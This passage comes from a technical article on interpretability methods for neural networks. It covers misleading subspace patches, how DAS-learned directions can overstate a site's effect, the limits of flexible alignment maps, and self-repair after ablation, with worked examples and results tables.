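$$F = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D}.$$

A value of 0% means the patch did not change the model's preference for the correct name, 100% means it removed that preference, and a value above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. A negative value means the patch strengthened the preference for the correct name.

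| Patch | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

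Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens that preference. The direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mix that the theory predicts.

The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect in the same test. The split is less exact here because Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that every later head ignores. They treated 192 of its 768 dimensions as connected, the ones that three of the name-copying heads use to decide where to attend. They also computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, while two random directions would typically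 score below 0.04. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified as the source of the signal write to the learned direction.

As the theory predicts, the MLP's activations on natural inputs separate the two name orders much more clearly along the disconnected part than along the connected part. In the direction that the later heads use, the MLP's output carries little information about name order before the patch and a great deal after it.

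The most informative control replaces the MLP's weights with random ones. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the random MLP's hidden activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the original direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the existence of such a direction in the real MLP cannot be evidence that it has learned something about them.

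They expect similar directions in many MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP's neurons receive the signal along with everything else in the residual stream. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space are disconnected, and some disconnected direction will probably carry the signal. The MLP can also write to almost any direction in the residual stream, including the one that the later component uses. DAS only has to combine the disconnected direction that carries the signal with a direction in neuron space that writes to the later component.

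### Editing facts where the model does not store them

In a second example, from the conference version of the same work, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they trained a direction in one MLP at the last token of the subject's name. With the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, patching along this direction could make the model give the other landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they used only the connected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

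This may explain a puzzling result about editing a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of a single MLP so that the model would give a false answer.

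On average, the edits achieved 99% of the greatest possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The location of the fact made no useful difference to their success. The correlation between the restoration effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the restoration effect raised this only to 94.8%. Location had little variance left to explain because almost every score was near the maximum, but the edits' success almost everywhere is still surprising.

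ROME makes a rank-1 edit to the MLP's output matrix by adding the product of two vectors, $W' = W + ab^\top$. For an activation $h$, this adds $(b \cdot h)\,a$ to the output. A patch along $v$ adds $(v \cdot \Delta)\,Wv$. Both add a fixed vector multiplied by a number computed from the activation. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch, some rank-1 edit has the same effect at the patched token.

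In the three-neuron network, changing the output weights from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(4, 2, 1)$ makes input 1 produce the output 5. The edit connects neuron 1 to the output, which it did not originally affect. Unlike a patch, the edit applies to every input, so input 2 now produces 10. ROME limits such side effects by choosing the edit that changes the MLP's typical outputs least.

Makelov and colleagues also approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with changes along a single direction, and the match was close from layer 20 to layer 35. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the increase in the false answer's probability fell below 0.1% of the maximum.

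A fact edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. It needs only an activation that identifies the subject and an output direction that favours the new answer. This was not tested on the GPT-J edits themselves, so it is a likely but unproven explanation of Hase and colleagues' result. The edits still serve their purpose, which is to change the model, but their success does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

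### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations, in which a network spreads a variable over many neurons. Natural activations can vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction that the network uses can have a disconnected part.

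Their counterexample is neuron 3 of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the connected part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is a fifth of the intended change, so the test would wrongly reject the correct direction.

However, this result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45. Scaling it up to length 1 makes the patch give 5, the full effect, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. Because the network has only one output, the connected part of any direction points along $(0, 2, 1)$, so the test cannot distinguish between directions.

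The test does distinguish them if neuron 3 belongs to a separate component, just as the residual stream is separate from the MLP in GPT-2. An MLP with only neurons 1 and 2 has output weights $(0, 2)$, so the connected part of the misleading direction is neuron 2 alone. Patching neuron 2 has no effect, while neuron 3 keeps its full effect. The counterexample therefore does not overturn the GPT-2 result, but it shows that the test's result depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between components.

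Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. The toy network can also be described using three coordinates, which are the sum of neurons 1 and 2, their difference, and neuron 3. In this description, the coordinates contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output, so the network computes $x - x + x$, and the patch changes one of two genuine signals that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues see no problem with a network having several correct descriptions of this kind.

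The output alone does not show which description is better. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule out that the layer-8 MLP contains two cancelling signals, but they give good reasons to doubt it. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and they would have to occur in every idle MLP where DAS can find such a direction. The random-weights control adds to the doubt by showing that a suitable pair of directions exists even without learning.

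Wu and colleagues also criticise the measurements, because the logit difference can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. But the average logit difference in the GPT-2 test was about 3.3, while in their example it was close to zero. A 46.7% decrease from 3.3 cuts the odds in favour of the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a considerable effect for one component of a mechanism that spreads its signal over several.

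Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces that particular answer. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues note that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply. The name-order experiment does not have this weakness because its test used new names and a new template.

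When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, edits along their directions changed about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The two groups therefore agree that the signal the network normally uses is in the residual stream, and disagree mainly about how to describe the weak effect in the MLP. The agreement matters more for a claim of planning, because the MLP contributes almost nothing to the model's normal choice of name, whether it contains a dormant pathway or two cancelling signals.

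### How to check for a dormant pathway

The most direct check is to patch along only the connected part of the direction, rescaled to length 1. If the effect survives, the original patch does not depend on a difference that later layers discard. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect.

The researcher should then compare how much natural inputs vary along each part. If the direction is misleading, they vary mainly along the disconnected part and very little along the connected one. Wu and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't enough by itself because, as with a probe, a correlation does not show that the network uses the direction.

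Another warning sign is a direction that has a strong effect when patching the whole component that contains it has none. Either the direction uses a dormant pathway, or something else in the component normally cancels the direction's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found learned directions with effects at sites where whole-state patching had no significant effect, and describes the dormant-pathway explanation as still disputed. This comparison can't replace the other checks, because the validated residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole state.

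Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible. All components write to it, so a signal at the patched position cannot bypass the patch the way it can bypass an MLP. But the researcher must know which later components use the signal before splitting the direction into connected and disconnected parts.

Steering needs a different check because adding $\alpha v$ moves the activation along a dormant direction without relying on any difference between inputs. Removing the disconnected part $n$ from $v$ does not change the steering effect, because $W(\alpha n) = 0$. The relevant check is whether natural inputs vary along the connected part of $v$, and whether that variation tracks the supposed plan.

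### A hypothetical plan direction

Consider a hypothetical agent that can take a left or a right route around a wall. A simple rule in one component looks at the nearest box and sends a signal $s$ to the output, with $s = 1$ for left and $s = -1$ for right. A separate MLP has two neurons. Neuron 1 holds a copy of $s$ that nothing uses, and neuron 2 is always zero. The agent goes left if

$$2 \times \text{neuron 2} + s > 0.$$

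A researcher suspects that the MLP stores a plan and trains a probe on its activations. The probe predicts the coming route from neuron 1 without error. DAS then finds the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. When the researcher patches along this direction from a left-going run into a right-going run, the MLP's activation changes from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The total becomes $2 - 1 = 1$, as in a natural left-going run, and the agent goes left.

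The researcher has a perfect probe and an edit that reliably switches the route, but the MLP does not influence the agent's normal choices. Patching only neuron 2, the connected part, would expose the error. Neuron 2 is zero in both runs, so the total stays at −1 and the agent still goes right. Recording both neurons on natural boards would confirm that neuron 1 varies with the route while neuron 2 never changes.

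If the researcher patched $s$ instead, the route would switch and the edit would pass all of these checks. The agent uses $s$ to choose its route, but it computes $s$ from the nearest box without comparing the two routes.

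## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state does

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained with DAS often change the output more than replacing the entire activation does, even at sites that the network uses. Most of this excess, they found, comes from the training objective.

### How DAS finds a subspace

DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. The researcher writes it as a causal model, a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one from those before it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method with a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Their causal model copies the inputs into variables $V_1$ and $V_2$ and outputs "true" if both are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network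 computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

We can test whether $h_1$ carries $V_1$ by running the network on the base input (false, true) and patching in the value of $h_1$ from the source input (true, true). In the causal model, copying $V_1$ from source to base changes the output to "true". In the network, copying $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is below 1.8, so the output stays "false" and the hypothesis fails for this neuron.

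But the network has only rotated its inputs by 20°. Rotating the activation back recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying $x_1$ from the source and rotating forward again gives $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$, and the network outputs "true", as the causal model predicts.

DAS learns such a rotation $R$ from data and does subspace patching in the rotated coordinates, with $P = R^\top D R$. Here $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates that should carry the variable and zeros elsewhere. For each training example, the causal model supplies the output $c$ that should follow the swap. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only $R$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

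$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_k \mid x_k, \tilde h_k\big).$$

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. The researcher chooses the size of the subspace in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the size too.

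DAS can reject hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for a causal model that computes the two equalities separately, while the best result from searching over groups of neurons was 60%. For a causal model that only stores the first object, DAS stayed near the chance level of 50%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on training data.

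### Why a part can exceed the whole

IIA measures whether the output changes as predicted, but not by how much. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the size of the change using the log odds of the source input's answer over the base input's answer. They use whole-state patching as their reference because it requires no training and transfers everything the network computed at that site.

One would expect part of the activation to have at most the effect of the whole. To see why it can have more, let $\Delta = h_{\text{src}} - h$ and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds, which gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning that the output responds linearly to the edit, whole-state patching has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

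$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

For any complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output back.

Suppose $w = (2, -1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of $2 - 1 = 1$. Patching only the first coordinate has a larger effect, 2, because it leaves out the second coordinate, whose effect of −1 counts against the answer.

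A learned direction can do slightly better still. For one pair of inputs, the largest effect of any single direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{10}\big) \approx 2.08.$$

The best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, at about $(0.99, 0.16)$. Patching along it changes the activation by $(1.13, 0.18)$, so the first coordinate changes more than it does between the two natural runs. This patch has an effect of 2.08, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −1.08, so the two effects again add up to 1.

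A learned direction can change the output more than the whole state does even when no two natural signals oppose each other. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so the two inputs differ only in the first coordinate. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, but patching along the best direction has an effect of 1.21 because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35. In the dormant-pathway case, where $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching the whole state has no effect and patching along the best direction has an effect of 0.5.

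The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, here from −1.08 to 2.08. Where a trained direction's effect falls within that range depends on the training objective.

### Changing only the training objective

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the patch's effect grows, even after the patch has reproduced the network's normal behaviour. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the log odds of the source answer are 2 when the network reads the source input. That answer then has a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. A patch that raises the log odds to 6 lowers the loss to 0.002, so training pushes the log odds beyond what the source input produces.

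Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether learned directions can change the output more than the whole state does, using fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first trained single directions at the readout, the last activation before the model computes its output scores. Patching the whole state there must reproduce the source input's output, so its effect is exactly $T$, the total effect of replacing the whole input.

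When trained with cross-entropy, DAS had an effect $e$ greater than $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. Training from the same initial directions with the squared error $(e - T)^2$, which penalises overshooting, brought the median effect to within 3% of $T$.

They also tested CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. It trains the patched model to match the full distribution of next-token probabilities from the source run, rather than to make one answer as likely as possible. Bao and colleagues argue that objectives that maximise probability make steering prone to overfitting. At the readout, CDAS had a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$, depending on the model, though individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95.

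The geometry also predicts how large the excess can become. If all pairs of inputs share one output gradient, the largest possible effect, as a multiple of $T$, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between that gradient and the average change in the activation. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3. The angle, measured before training, predicted the largest effect that a separate search found with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which limits its output scores in a way that the linear approximation handles less well.

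The whole state may include a second feature that opposes the one under study, which would explain why a learned direction has a larger effect. In CausalGym, a benchmark for comparing methods of this kind, the pairs for testing subject–verb agreement change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases. The excess also remained in 223 of 224 cases on unseen prompts about facts such as a city's language, but it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template.

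### Effects where the network has almost none

Most planning experiments edit activations in earlier layers, where the answer can also depend on other positions, so researchers must measure the effect of patching the whole state at one site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 sites in six models with up to about a billion parameters. Each site was a region of the input sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the sites.

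A stricter reference is the larger of a site's effect when its whole state is patched alone and its contribution when another region of the same layer is patched too. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output significantly even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect by this measure. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$, but one in ten exceeded 0.43 times $T$.

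The following results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words. Effects are in multiples of $T$, averaged over 100 pairs of reviews.

| Site | Whole state, stricter measure | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
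| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Patching the learned direction at "cherished" moves the answer almost as far as changing the whole review, while patching the complete activation there moves it only a tenth as much. The learned-direction patch increases the attention weights from later positions to "cherished", so those positions take more information from it. Holding every later attention weight at its value in the unpatched run removes most of the effect (last column). It removes none of the effect of patching at the readout, because the model computes its answer directly from that activation.

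Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the amount by which DAS exceeded whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. The learned directions therefore rely much more on changing attention than the natural activations do.

Training with a squared error against the measured effect of whole-state patching also reduced the excess inside the network, bringing the learned direction's effect close to that target. With $T$ as the target, the same loss still overshot by a median of 0.09 times $T$, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy, because a single site normally produces only part of $T$. CDAS, which targets the output of the complete source run, did not solve the problem either, since it changed the output at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect.

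Even an untrained direction can change the output more than whole-state patching does. Outside one group of tasks, the average difference between activations gave 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times that effect.

### Re-examining a benchmark

CausalGym (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven methods on 29 linguistic tasks and ranks them by how strongly their patches change the output. DAS ranks first, and its score is a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size.

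Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the base and source positions to its patches in the wrong order, an error that affects 19 tasks. After they fixed this, probes and differences between averages scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored above whole-state patching on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they re-ran. When they rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models, almost all of DAS's lead came from effects that whole-state patching did not produce at the same sites.

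CausalGym's own control supports the same conclusion. It subtracts each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. After this subtraction, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes. The ranking therefore shows that DAS is the best of these methods at changing the output, but not that it is the best at locating a variable.

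Some earlier results held up in the comparison. On one rebuilt map, whole-state patching was strongest at the sites along the information path inferred in the original benchmark work. A published sentiment direction had scored 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching gives exactly 100%. The score was less anomalous than it looked, because the re-run gave 114.7% with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

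### What to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the layer, and give its uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned effect by the larger of these values. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
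3. If the learned direction has an effect but whole-state patching does not, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They recommend always repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone is not enough, because once whole-state patching gets every answer right, IIA cannot show that the learned patch changes the output more.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether a direction is correct. In the worked example, the first coordinate might carry the variable under study while the second carries an unrelated signal that opposes it. Whole-state patching would then understate the variable's own contribution. The check can also miss a misleading direction. The one in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network has exactly the same effect as patching all three neurons, so comparing the two would not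 reveal the problem.

The work is also a recent preprint, and its central theoretical results hold only to first order. The approximation was accurate at the readout in most models, but inside the network at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly by changing attention. The measured comparison between DAS and whole-state patching does not depend on the approximation, but it can miss an effect spread over three or more regions. The detailed maps come mainly from small models.

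### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS normally allows only rotations, which assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace. Some features may have a more complicated shape, which curved maps could capture. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it.

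The theorem also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each input produces a unique activation at every layer, and that every output can be produced by some activation at each layer. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation and select another activation that gives the required answer, so the map itself can supply the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

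Sutter and colleagues also used the same kind of name-completion task as Makelov and colleagues, with an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. With a flexible but reversible map, they reached an IIA of 100% even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, such a map had near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely.

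The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the training names. Testing on new names is therefore an important control. Restricting the map to rotations also helps, but does not fully solve the problem. Geiger and colleagues found that even ordinary DAS could raise IIA in a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy. A single linear direction is enough to produce the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measure.

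### When the learned direction is called a plan

Suppose a researcher trains a direction to make an agent turn left, using activations from runs in which it went left. The agent changes its route only if the log odds of turning left rise by at least 1.5. The learned direction raises them by 2.08, which redirects the agent. The complete activation from a run in which it went left raises them by only 1, so the agent keeps its original route. Editing this site can therefore redirect the agent, but the site's normal contribution is less than half as large as the learned effect suggests.

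The length of the edit would not reveal this oversized effect, because a patch along a learned direction is never longer than the difference between the two natural activations. The counterfactual latent loss of Grant and colleagues penalises distance from natural states but does not penalise an oversized effect.

The word "plan" comes from the causal model that the researcher wrote. One causal model might have a variable for the whole route, and another might have one for only the next turn. If both predict the same output for every swap in the training data, DAS receives identical labels and can return the same direction with the same IIA. The experiment then can't show whether that direction represents the whole route or only the next turn. Better training data would include boards on which two routes begin with the same move, so that changing the route should change a later move but not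 the first.

Even a perfect IIA can leave it unclear what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% that seemed to represent whether one word's meaning entails the other's, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words' identities, which suffice to compute the relation, so the subspace didn't store the relation itself. Likewise, a subspace labelled "route" could represent the positions of the boxes, which later layers use to choose each move by a rule.

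Bush and colleagues trained their probes to read the Sokoban agent's activations rather than to redirect the agent, so their vectors are less exposed to this kind of inflation.

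## Self-repair: why removing a component can hide what it does

Removing a component, or ablating it, can make it look less influential than it is, whereas training a direction can exaggerate its influence. After the removal, later components receive different input, and their outputs often change in ways that partly compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair, or the hydra effect.

### Direct and total effects

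A component of a transformer can influence the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read from the stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with definitions from causal inference. Let $a$ be the component's normal output, $\tilde a$ the value that replaces it, $m(a)$ the outputs of all later components when the component outputs $a$, and $L$ an answer's logit, or raw score. Written as losses, the definitions are

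$$\mathrm{DE} = L(a, m(a)) - L(\tilde a, m(a)), \qquad \mathrm{TE} = L(a, m(a)) - L(\tilde a, m(\tilde a)).$$

The direct effect (DE) is the effect of removing a component while holding later components at their normal outputs. The total effect (TE) also includes the later components' reactions. Compensation is the difference, $\mathrm{DE} - \mathrm{TE}$.

Suppose component A adds 2.0 to a logit and a later component B adds 0.5. When a researcher ablates A, B's contribution rises to 1.9. The logit falls from 2.5 to 1.9, so A's total effect is 0.6, although its direct effect was 2.0, because B compensates for the other 1.4.

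A quite different network gives the same three numbers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a later component that subtracts 70% of whatever an earlier component adds.

| Network | State | A adds | B adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | Normal | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B is a backup | A ablated | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B is an eraser | Normal | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
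| B is an eraser | A ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, B takes over most of A's work when A is removed. The total effect of 0.6 therefore understates A's role, since A normally supplies most of the score. In the second network, B always cancels part of what A adds and has nothing left to subtract once A is removed, so 0.6 is a fair measure of A's net contribution.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

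The first known case of self-repair came from the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads, separate units within the attention modules, do most of the final copying. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call them name mover heads. When the researchers ablated all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%.

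Other heads had started to copy the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name mover heads. In the unedited model, four of these closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name. Someone studying only the unedited model would have had little reason to group them together.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention module or MLP with its output on 15 other prompts. They then measured the change in each later layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer.

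In the reported examples, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while most others barely changed. Some late MLPs normally lowered the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from the MLPs lowering the score less, rather than from another attention layer contributing more.

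Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

### Suppression, rescaling and noise

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one form of erasure in detail. After "All's fair in love and", early components of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again. In response, an attention head in layer 10 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The paper attributes 76.9% of this head's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism.

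In the name-completion task, this head and a similar one in layer 11 lower the score of the correct name because the name movers predict it. Ablating the name movers removes that prediction, so the two heads stop suppressing the name. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair among later heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so they attend to the name and copy it more when the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain which part of the name movers' output controls the backup heads.

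These results come from narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text, in several model families. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, that effect did not predict the result of ablation at all.

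Part of the compensation needs no component to change its behaviour. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes, the change in the logit is

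$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L - \frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DE}.$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is only 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ rather than $-0.5$, so the rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Elsewhere they give 30% as an upper estimate of normalisation's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating it as a rough indication. The choice of ablation also matters, because zeroing a head changes the stream's length most and can take the network off distribution.

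Sparse sets of neurons in the last MLP supplied much of the remaining compensation by subtracting less than usual. These neurons differed between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### A response that was there all along

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that later components always respond to the ablated component in the same proportion, and that ablation only makes this response visible rather than causing them to react to damage.

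They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons by steps. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about truth, and −1 is the signal from a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution $E$ of a later unit to the verdict approximately followed a line,

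$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $b$ comes from other routes and $\gamma$ is the unit's fixed response to the edited neurons. Take $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$. The unit contributes 0 in the normal model and 1 once the signal is gone. A single ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on, but its response to the signal never changed.

Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three doses and used them to predict responses at two intermediate doses, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In the name-completion task, seven of the ten heads that their edit could reach also followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

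This evidence is not enough to draw a conclusion about networks in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and they note that other smooth curves could fit the same points. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, but inverting a signal, as they did, may not shorten the residual stream as much as removing a head, as Rushing and Nanda did.

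If they are right, self-repair is a weaker reason to discount a small ablation effect. A later component that always opposes a signal also opposes the signal's natural variation across inputs. The total effect is then small because the signal normally has little net influence.

The amount of compensation also depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models, choosing the heads so that each model lost a similar direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding the most responsive backup heads at their normal outputs, and again while also holding the suppressing heads at theirs. The table gives the results, in logits, for three of the models.

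| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads slightly increased the preference for the correct name. Preventing the later heads from changing eliminated nearly all of the compensation. In the largest model, compensation offset only about a third of the loss, which rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when the later heads were held fixed.

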